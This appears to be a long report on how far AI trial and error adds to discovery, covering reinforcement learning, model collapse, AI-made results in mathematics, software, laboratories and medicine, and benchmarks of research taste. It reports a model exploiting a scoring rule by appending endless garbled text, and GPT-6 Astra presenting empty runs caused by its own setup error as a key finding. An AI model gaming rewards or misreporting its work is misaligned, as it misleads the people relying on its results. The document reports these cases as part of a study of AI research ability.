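Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether a model ever happened to find a complete solution during training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with tasks simple enough to control fully. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they change 34512 to 45123 and then to 75123. Qu taught three small language models each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning to train them on sequences of two to four operations.

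All three models performed the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test sequences in 64 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, two of them still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma, reached 48 percent accuracy. According to its training records, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

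A few examples had the same effect on one of the models that had failed. After Qu showed it 100 worked sequences, its accuracy was 6 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 45 percent. Its pass@64 rose from 18 to 48 percent, so it was also solving problems that had been out of its practical reach.

The same account may reconcile two other results. As Qu recounts, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such gain unless the model had first seen some two-part problems, after which it improved on problems with three to five parts. A model may need examples only when it rarely finds a combination by luck. Qu's models were small and the tasks artificial, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to larger systems, but the scoring formula still gives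 reason to expect trouble whenever every attempt fails.

Cai and colleagues used this to push models past their starting range. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the edge of what a model could do, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and then went back to reinforcement learning. Adding this small amount of social learning to the models' individual learning raised pass@256 to an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point.

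The line between a new ability and a sharper old one is also not always clear. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right one time in ten, it will complete the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it will complete all ten steps 35 percent of the time. The model could already do each step occasionally, so one could call this sharpening, but the full solution may be one that nobody has written down.

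Developers already build sets of problems that increase in difficulty step by step. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model that practised on ordinary problems scored 40 percent on problems made by joining three together, while one that practised on joined pairs scored 69 percent.

A ladder helps only if the model already takes each step of the missing solution occasionally. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on mathematics problems that required a qualitatively different strategy. Since then, by Alpöge's account, Claude has supplied a crucial idea for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't show which stage of training that idea came from, so it is unclear how much credit belongs to trial and error. Still, Claude's contribution makes it hard to maintain that language models can only return what people have already worked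 out.

### When nothing outside checks the output

All these loops train a model on its own output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that models can decay when each new one learns from text that the previous one produced. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose 1 percent of the recipes that a model writes are for rye bread, and its successor learns from a random sample of 100 recipes. There is a 37 percent chance that the sample contains no rye bread recipes, which would leave the successor no way to learn about rye bread. Errors can also build up, because nothing removes them. A correction by Shumailov and colleagues (2025) changed an assumption in the theoretical part of the paper, but not the experimental finding.

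The result depends on how developers choose the text. If they keep the original human recipes and add the new ones, rye bread can't vanish this way. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* is more pessimistic, describing collapse as highly sensitive to even small amounts of AI-generated text. That can't be true of all such text. Midway through their training run, Tang and colleagues went back to the base model and trained it on solutions written by its more advanced version, keeping only those with correct answers. On the 2026 edition of a difficult school mathematics competition, the resulting model scored 88.1 percent, compared with 84.2 percent for the version that had written the solutions.

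Tang and colleagues could discard wrong solutions because they had correct answers to compare them with, but a model that has to judge its own work lacks this check. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that self-correction usually stops helping after a few rounds, and that a model's mistaken reflections can reinforce its errors. The same difficulty appeared in EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that invented and revised its own rules of thumb. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

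An outside test protects against error better than it protects variety, because it can reject wrong answers but can't bring back a right one that the model has stopped trying. Tang and colleagues kept only the shortest correct solution to each problem, so they would have discarded a longer, more unusual one even if it was sound. The fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues measured may be a mild form of the same loss, in which the remaining answers are all correct but less varied.

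### What people still supply

Most language models start with text supplied by people, and this text strongly affects what trial and error can add later. When Bansal and colleagues added mathematics-heavy text to the first stage of training, their model gained much more from reinforcement learning on competition problems. Making the model four times larger hardly increased the gain. For settled subjects, people need to contribute the text only once, since works such as Euclid's geometry can be reused for each new model.

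Text about things that change has to be updated. AI systems can do some of this themselves when they have access to what changed. For example, they can run a new version of a programming tool and see which old instructions now fail. But they can't learn how a mill's new flour behaves until someone gives them some to test or writes down what happened when they used it.

AI systems also need new tasks as they learn. Tang and colleagues found that too many easy problems waste computing and stall learning, so the problems must get harder as the model improves. AlphaProof's translated exercises and the self-set puzzles of *Absolute Zero* show that machines can do much of the work of supplying these problems when a computer can check the answers. But a self-set puzzle only has to be checkable and suitably hard, and nothing in the training process requires it to be a problem that anyone needs solved.

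How often people must contribute to scoring depends on what the answers are checked against. A proof checker such as Lean needs little further human work once it is built, because it applies the same rules to every proof. Other verifiers need something new for each question. Tang and colleagues describe their training as free of human-annotated data, yet each solution still had to match a reference answer. Once the answers became too varied for simple matching, the team used a second language model to compare them with the reference answers.

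Researchers also have to fix scoring rules that models exploit. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, the layout rule didn't require the model to stop after its answer, and the model learned to add endless garbled text. They solved this by giving credit only to responses that ended properly.

Silver and Sutton accept both measurements of the physical world and people's reports of their own experience as grounded rewards. Each new measurement or report uses time or materials. The assistant's test kitchen can use the same oven thermometer for years, but each new flour requires another batch of loaves, and somebody has to taste them.

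## The record of AI-run discovery in mathematics, software and laboratories

A model that can learn from its own trials may still discover very little. By December 2026, AI systems had produced enough results to assess this. Most are in mathematics and computing, where checking an answer takes computer time, and fewer are in laboratories, where it takes reagents and days of waiting. "An AI discovered it" can describe different divisions of work between people and AI, so for each result it matters who chose the question, who ran the trials, who or what checked the outcome and what people did afterwards.

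### An algorithm nobody had asked for

One of the best-documented results concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work, and decades of research had made it only slightly faster. Researchers had made similarly little progress on all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, which took about n³ steps for n points. Many came to assume that neither problem could be solved substantially faster. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved that assumption with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP.

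The speed-up has almost no practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is 1.6 percent smaller than n², and the constant factors that such formulas leave out would probably outweigh the difference. The result matters for theory because computer scientists had spent years writing reductions, which are recipes for turning one problem into another. If a reduction turns 3SUM into some problem B, then a fast method for B would also solve 3SUM quickly. Hardly anyone expected a fast method for 3SUM, so researchers took each reduction as evidence that B was hard too. Now that one such B has turned out to be easier than they thought, the same reductions give faster methods for many other problems, including one that biologists use to compare folded RNA molecules.

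The problem that was solved is to compute selected entries of a very large table. Each entry comes from multiplying a row of D numbers by a column of D numbers, pair by pair, and adding the results. Suppose D is 100 and only one entry in ten is wanted. Computing the wanted entries one at a time takes 10 multiplications for every entry in the full table. The best shortcut for the whole table takes roughly one per entry, but most of that work goes into unwanted entries. The new algorithm takes about 0.75, ignoring constant factors and assuming an enormous table. It adapts a method for whole tables that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, skipping the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Most known methods don't allow this kind of pruning, but Coppersmith's builds on an identity, published by Arnold Schönhage in 1981, whose sparse structure does.

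An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to investigate open questions in the theory of cryptography, and asked it to verify and improve some constructions whose security depended on a problem related to 3SUM being hard. The model, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call Claude, instead found an algorithm that makes the problem easier, first for typical inputs and then for all of them. Nobody had set it this problem, so the model in effect chose the question within an area that a person had chosen. The session ran to 16 million output tokens, or very roughly 12 million words, without any human input.

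The identity, Coppersmith's method and the reductions all came from people, but most human mathematics also builds on other people's work. A more telling test is whether the answer was already there to copy, and there is unusually good evidence that it was not. Before Claude found the combination that worked, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who specialize in this area, had tried to prune table methods in much the same way using other identities, without success.

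Anthropic shared the algorithm with the researchers in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They worked to understand it, simplified the presentation, and replaced one of the model's reductions with published ones that tied the result more closely to earlier work. They also extended the algorithm to tables whose wanted entries aren't known in advance, which refuted parts of three further conjectures. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed within the month.

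After Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to certify the main results, and every earlier result they rely on, in the proof checker Lean. The certification covers the algorithms for integers, but the versions for arbitrary real numbers rest on the written proof, for which Alman and Vassilevska Williams take responsibility. The work also left them with new questions, such as whether a computer can decide in far fewer than n² steps if any three of n points lie on a line. The new algorithm doesn't help with this question, because the known reductions turn the problem it solves into the problem about points, not the reverse.

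### Two famous conjectures

People chose the question behind the unit distance conjecture long before an AI model worked on it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for arbitrarily large n, some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not aimed it at this one in particular.

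According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof again and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that 0.014 works.

The construction uses ideas that algebraic number theorists knew well but that geometers had not expected to need. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to the companion paper, thought that AI systems have an edge because they can keep going longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed. If the tools already existed, nobody had been prepared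 to spend a long time on an unlikely combination of them, and doing so is exploration even when each tool is old. In a passage that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes, Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, similarly says that the model drew on difficult mathematics that humans had produced, but that no human deserves credit for the solution.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six months later needed much more human direction. Levent Alpöge chose the question, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between his months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt.

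The checking was almost entirely mechanical. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the reviewers confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

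People could then trust the proof but not read it. Alpöge said that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the short outline Alpöge published made so little sense that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November still assumed thirteen statements without proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre for his talk on 1 December. For those who regard understanding as the goal of mathematics, most of the work remains to be done.

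People were also still exploring the same problem themselves. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

These results are enough to show that AI adds to what people discover, which is the modest version of the optimistic reply. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues includes a rate of AI discovery, and in mathematics that rate is clearly above zero. Its size is harder to estimate because companies mostly publish their successes. OpenAI measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but did not say in its announcement how many other Erdős problems the model tried and failed to solve. Estimating the rate requires that number and the cost of the failures.

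Some successes were accidental. Anthropic describes a result on the Riemann zeta function from August 2026, three months before the full proof, as an unintended by-product of a staff member's request. Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This result and the 3SUM algorithm, another accident, suggest that a capable model will find things its users weren't looking for as well as answer their questions. It is less clear whether the same would happen outside mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding.

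### Programmers' missing questions

Software allows a test of the stronger claim, that AI makes up for exploration people give up. Programmers stopped posting questions and answers in public while models were learning to fix code by running it.

The fall in public questions is well established. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to those sites. The votes that posts received did not change significantly, and experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers, so the lost activity was not just beginners'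 questions that the site had already answered many times.

The decline has since become much steeper. The site's public data show about 109,000 new questions in November 2022, about 26,000 in December 2024 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. The public record has gone from growing by thousands of entries a day to perhaps a hundred. December is a quiet month, however, and the later figures have no comparison group. The site was also losing users before ChatGPT, and some programmers moved to chat groups or to the discussion pages of individual projects.

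Over the same years, models became far better at programming, partly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used it to train R1, released in January 2025, on programming problems with prepared test cases. In 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues had collected 2,294 real faults and requests from public software projects in *SWE-bench*, and the best model they tested resolved about 2 percent of them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 72.7 percent of a smaller, hand-checked set from the same collection. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and bigger models and better tools also contributed, but the improvement is too large for these factors to explain entirely.

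An AI agent can learn individually by reproducing a bug, trying a repair, running the tests and trying again. For a programmer with a bug, this probably makes up for the missing answers on Stack Overflow.

What AI agents discover doesn't always enter the public record. Suppose an agent tries five repairs for a fault in a new version of a library, and the fifth works. The repair goes into one company's private code, and the four failures stay in a log that nobody reads. When a programmer elsewhere meets the same fault, another copy of the agent has to start from the beginning. The AI's developer may train on such logs where customers allow it, so that the next model learns the repair. But the knowledge is then inside a product, and other people can't correct, dispute or build on it without querying that product. The 3SUM algorithm, by contrast, appeared in a paper within weeks, and Anthropic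 put the code that certifies it online.

I think the written record has become less valuable for faults that a test exposes. People kept it mainly to avoid repeating slow work, so if an agent can rediscover a repair in two minutes, society loses little when nobody writes it down. This reasoning is much less convincing for the other things programmers used to tell each other, such as which of two libraries had become a burden after three years, or which clever design their colleagues could never understand. An agent can't learn these by running the code once, and no test fails when it gets them wrong.

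Monthly counts of questions don't separate these kinds of knowledge, so they can't show how much of the loss machine trials have replaced. A score on *SWE-bench* can't show this either, because people reported the faults in the benchmark and wrote the tests used to check the repairs. A better study would compare how well agents and programmers use tools released after people largely stopped asking programming questions in public with how well they use similar tools from the years when public discussion was common. If agents did as well with the newer tools, that would be good evidence for the optimistic reply. It would also help to know how many different problems agents solve in a year, and how many of the solutions reach anyone besides the customer who paid for them.

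### Experiments that need a laboratory

Researchers have been automating physical experiments for years, and the recent change is that language models now take part in deciding what to try.

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers have connected language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot scientist built for drug development. People chose the organism, baker's yeast, and supplied the system with what biologists know about its genes, its metabolism and earlier experiments. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the system then identified questions, recommended experiments to answer them, evaluated the results, updated its stored knowledge and repeated the cycle. The underlying study, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), reports that glutamate makes a compound called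 spermine more harmful to yeast growth.

That is new knowledge, though on a small scale. Chalmers doesn't report how many experiments were run or what share of the hypotheses survived them, so the account supports the claim that such a system can make discoveries but doesn't show how often it does. Ross King, who leads the work, and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova stress that the aim today is for the system to take over the more routine parts of forming hypotheses and designing experiments. King expects people to keep setting priorities, interpreting the wider context and developing research programmes.

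A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its partners described AutoDNA, an AI-run laboratory, in *Nature* in November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language. One AI agent plans the work, and others search the literature, choose reagents, write code for the instruments and analyse the results. Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) describes several demonstrations. In the longest, the system encoded digital data in 78 strands of DNA, made the strands, sequenced them and recovered the data exactly. This took 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations. People mainly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them.

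Storing data in DNA was already a known technique, so that run is stronger evidence that the system can sustain long work than that it can make discoveries. In another experiment, AutoDNA tried different buffers, detergents, concentrations and reaction times to improve a method of building DNA one unit at a time, without a predefined list of combinations. It reached an average yield of 97.8 percent per step. Errors accumulate, so at that rate about 64 percent of strands would be complete after 20 steps and 11 percent after 100. Human experts had already published similar yields. AutoDNA therefore matched human exploration on a solved problem, which would be useful if it can do the same on unsolved ones.

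OpenAI's protein designs were easier to propose than to test. GPT-6.2 supplied sequences and picked candidates with help from more specialised models. UA.News (2026), in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, reports that about 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets. If each design had that chance independently, a laboratory would need to test 20 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. That success rate would be ample for a mathematician with a proof checker, who can discard failures with almost no effort. A laboratory has to produce and test every failed protein, and a protein that binds is still far from being a medicine.

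An instrument reading also needs more interpretation than a proof checker's result. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials around the clock, reported in 2023 that it had produced dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the team's paper in *Nature* later carried a correction (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). The robots had mixed, baked and X-rayed real powders, but researchers disagreed about what the X-rays meant. An automated laboratory can therefore run many real trials and still add errors to the record, as the poor AI explorer did in the simulation by Collins and colleagues.

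The A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but laboratories are still far slower than computers. If each of AlphaProof's hundred million practice proofs were an hour-long experiment, a laboratory running them one at a time without a break would need more than 11,000 years.

Faster AI can't remove most of this delay. One of AutoDNA's demonstrations, a test for a pig virus, includes five rounds in which the sample has to sit at 39 °C for five minutes, which a better model couldn't shorten. Equipment also fails. When a rack jams or a sample spills in the A-Lab at night, the robots sometimes can't recover, and a graduate student is messaged and tries to fix the problem remotely. Successful laboratories are also hard to copy. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who wrote a commentary on AutoDNA, warns that instruments from different manufacturers use different programming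 interfaces, so without a common standard every autonomous laboratory could become a separate engineering project. By comparison, dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof on their own computers within about a day of its release and got the same result.

Simulation can save some of the expense. AutoDNA runs its code in a simulated laboratory first, and in one experiment this showed that the code would have started reading a sample before anyone had put it in the instrument. The simulation could catch that mistake because the developers had built in how the equipment works. It can't predict how an enzyme will behave in a buffer that nobody has tried. Zou observes that AI may design a promising molecule in minutes, but testing it still takes weeks or months and a great deal of human labour.

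### When the instrument is a patient

Trials are slowest in medicine, because the final test of a drug is its effect on the people who take it. Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the drugs furthest along in development that AI helped to discover. The disease has no known cause and gradually stiffens the lungs with scar tissue. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, chose the disease. Its AI systems then identified a protein called TNIK as a target and generated a molecule to block it.

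*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the first test of whether the drug might help patients. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew which treatment each patient received. The main purpose was to test safety. Twelve of the 17 patients on the placebo had at least one adverse event, compared with 13 of 18 on the lowest dose and 15 of 18 in each of the other two groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

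The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day (95 percent confidence interval, a gain of 10.9 to a gain of 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

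The difference between the groups is 118.7 millilitres, which would be a substantial benefit if it held up. But a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range from a loss of about 11 millilitres to a gain of about 248, so chance could still explain the difference. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years. The result is promising evidence that AI can propose a useful drug, but it isn't enough to establish that AI has done so.

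People did almost everything after the proposal. Doctors recruited and monitored the patients, who accepted the risk of side effects from a molecule that might not help them. That risk limits how freely anyone can explore. A model practising mathematics can fail a million times overnight, but a failed drug can injure someone, so researchers need good reasons and permission before each trial. Better AI could still reduce the number of failures by choosing better molecules, and that may be its largest contribution to medicine. For rentosertib, the remaining uncertainty is about how it affects patients, and halving the width of that range would take roughly four times as many patients in each group.

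## How AI exploration compares with human exploration in variety and choice of problem

The rentosertib trial and the 3SUM algorithm show that AI systems can propose things worth testing. But a population also benefits from variety in what its members try, and from the occasional person who takes up a problem that everyone else had dismissed. To replace human explorers, AI would have to search about as widely as they do and choose its problems about as well. Success on problems that somebody has already picked is weak evidence that it can do either.

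### How alike the answers are

Sameness is easiest to measure on requests that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations, including requests for a motto and a product description, and sent each one 50 times to each of 25 language models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Unrelated texts have a similarity close to 0, and identical texts have a similarity of 1. The answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the same family produced the same nine-word motto.

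A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how two different ideas would score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of answers from the original team's data that met the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, because they still shared a topic, a rough length and a chatbot's tone.

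| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20–32% |
| Same request, all pairs from one model | 61% |

Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since pairs from one model pass the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

Counting the ideas directly is more informative than measuring distances between texts. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Some answers listed several metaphors. Of the 617 that gave a single metaphor, 85 percent used the river, so two of those answers picked at random would both be about rivers 72 percent of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they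 tried.

People might do no better, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither team has a matched set of human answers to compare with the models' answers, though that comparison matters most here. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers from online workers, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Copying from AI is already making the comparison harder to carry out.

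Users can also ask for variety, but on the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues, this makes the most common idea less dominant without clearly producing more ideas. They tried five rewordings of the prompt, one of which told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then do something else. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that had a classifiable idea, and the answers were much more spread out on the embedding measures. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas little weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase small enough to be chance.

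The models could produce other metaphors, though. In the original test, 26 of the 37 metaphors for time appeared only in answers that listed several. Someone can get these by asking for a list, but then has to choose among them.

Running many different models also helps somewhat. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers and found that the 50 most alike came from about 8 of the 25 models. Those 50 would have come from one model if each model's ideas were entirely its own, and from about 22, by Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation, if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The models are therefore partly distinct, and a mixture of them should share fewer errors than copies of one. But a mixture of 15 models still gave a river four times in five.

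### Searching when the goal is fixed

Metaphors are a poor guide to how a system explores when it gets feedback. With a fixed goal and a score, recent models explore very well, and on some tests better than people.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into unfamiliar games and makes them work out the rules by trying things. It tests fairly directly how well a player balances new moves against known ones, because the player has to experiment enough to learn the rules without wasting moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to the trade publication R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. On 96 percent of levels, it used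 fewer actions than the median person.

Designing experiments is closer to what scientists do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't distort the comparison. Twenty-four experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed about 43 percent of the computing the expert used (95 percent confidence interval, 23 to 87 percent), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much.

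Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, which *TasteVal* leaves out because every problem is fixed in advance. The result is still evidence against the view that AI cannot acquire a good sense of which experiment to run next.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents more freedom. Each team of five agents worked on one known fault in a small language model, such as sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same tests. They covered seven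 of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and it took the lead after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct contest. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If human and AI ideas were equally good and equally varied, the best of 150 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas submitted for each fault, would lie only 1.0 above it. The agents would win by a wide margin without having better ideas. Part of that lead would be luck in the scoring, but part would be real, because someone who can afford 150 attempts does find better methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

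On three of the seven faults, the agents also faced weak human competition, because no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

The agents' search was narrow. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on well-known earlier work. On power seeking, 95 percent of their methods came from a single, different family. On some faults, though, the agents switched to another family when it began to score better. Thirty human ideas across seven faults are too few to show whether people would have explored more broadly. Across the ten faults, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did, but this doesn't rule out a better method that no agent tried.

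Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents would become more original if required to. A language model judge rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking at 39 and 42, and the human ideas at 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents' individual ideas were no more conventional than people's. When the agents could run only methods that the judge considered novel enough, the winning methods were rated 64 and 66 and scored at least as well as the earlier winners on the tests the agents were working on. In a broader audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

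This is better evidence than the metaphors for the reply that AI systems can produce variety on request, but it covers only two faults and relies on a language model to judge novelty. Sampling for odd ideas would also be less attractive in a laboratory, where every failed trial is expensive.

### Choosing what is worth doing

People chose the problems in *TasteVal* and in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor to deserve one, so agents have nothing to measure improvement against. Someone first has to notice the fault and decide that it matters.

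*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that ability by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. A language model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals about which researchers felt strongly confident and whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77 percent.

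The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance or not far behind people. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents, which suggests that general ability doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69 percent right. If those pairs are among the same 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, even though a proposal can answer its question very directly and still not be worth a year's work.

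The human figure of 77 percent needs as much caution as the model's. It covers only pairs that survived two rounds of filtering for agreement, so people look reliable partly because Baig and colleagues removed pairs on which they disagreed. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. The ground truth is also the researchers' opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so a model that disagreed with them could in principle be right.

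The 53 percent may even help a research community explore, because researchers who disagree about what is promising will work on different things. One model that made every choice would remove that variety, even if it judged slightly better than the average researcher. A model that judged near chance would keep plenty of variety but would spend a lot of money on bad projects.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) evaluates AI agents' choice of problems by comparing their proposals with the papers that a research community published after a cutoff date. An AI proposal that matches no later paper could be a good idea that everyone missed, so blinded experts also rated the unmatched proposals. They considered them less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the agents had failed to anticipate. This is evidence against the unmatched proposals being good ideas that were overlooked, but it is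 somewhat weaker than it seems, because the human papers had already made it to publication and the AI proposals had not faced any such test.

Developers can train models for this kind of foresight. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), graduate students with reviewing experience compared proposals from a model trained to anticipate later research with proposals from a model that was only prompted. They preferred the trained model's proposals on every dimension and found them hard to distinguish from ones the researchers had derived from published papers. In 18 of 60 comparisons, they rated the proposals equally exciting.

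Training can improve a model's judgment, or at least make its proposals more appealing to experts. But this training rewards the model for proposing what people would have done next. The model becomes a very good social learner, and as it improves, it adds less to what the community would have explored without it. Training a model to find neglected problems that turn out to matter would need a different reward. Citations are one candidate. *TastyBench* finds that current models are bad at predicting how fast papers collect citations, but its creators suspect that citation speed is a poor measure of a good project.

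The research group Epoch AI has tried to hand its own work to models, which tests their ability both to choose research problems and to investigate them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish their answers, so 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

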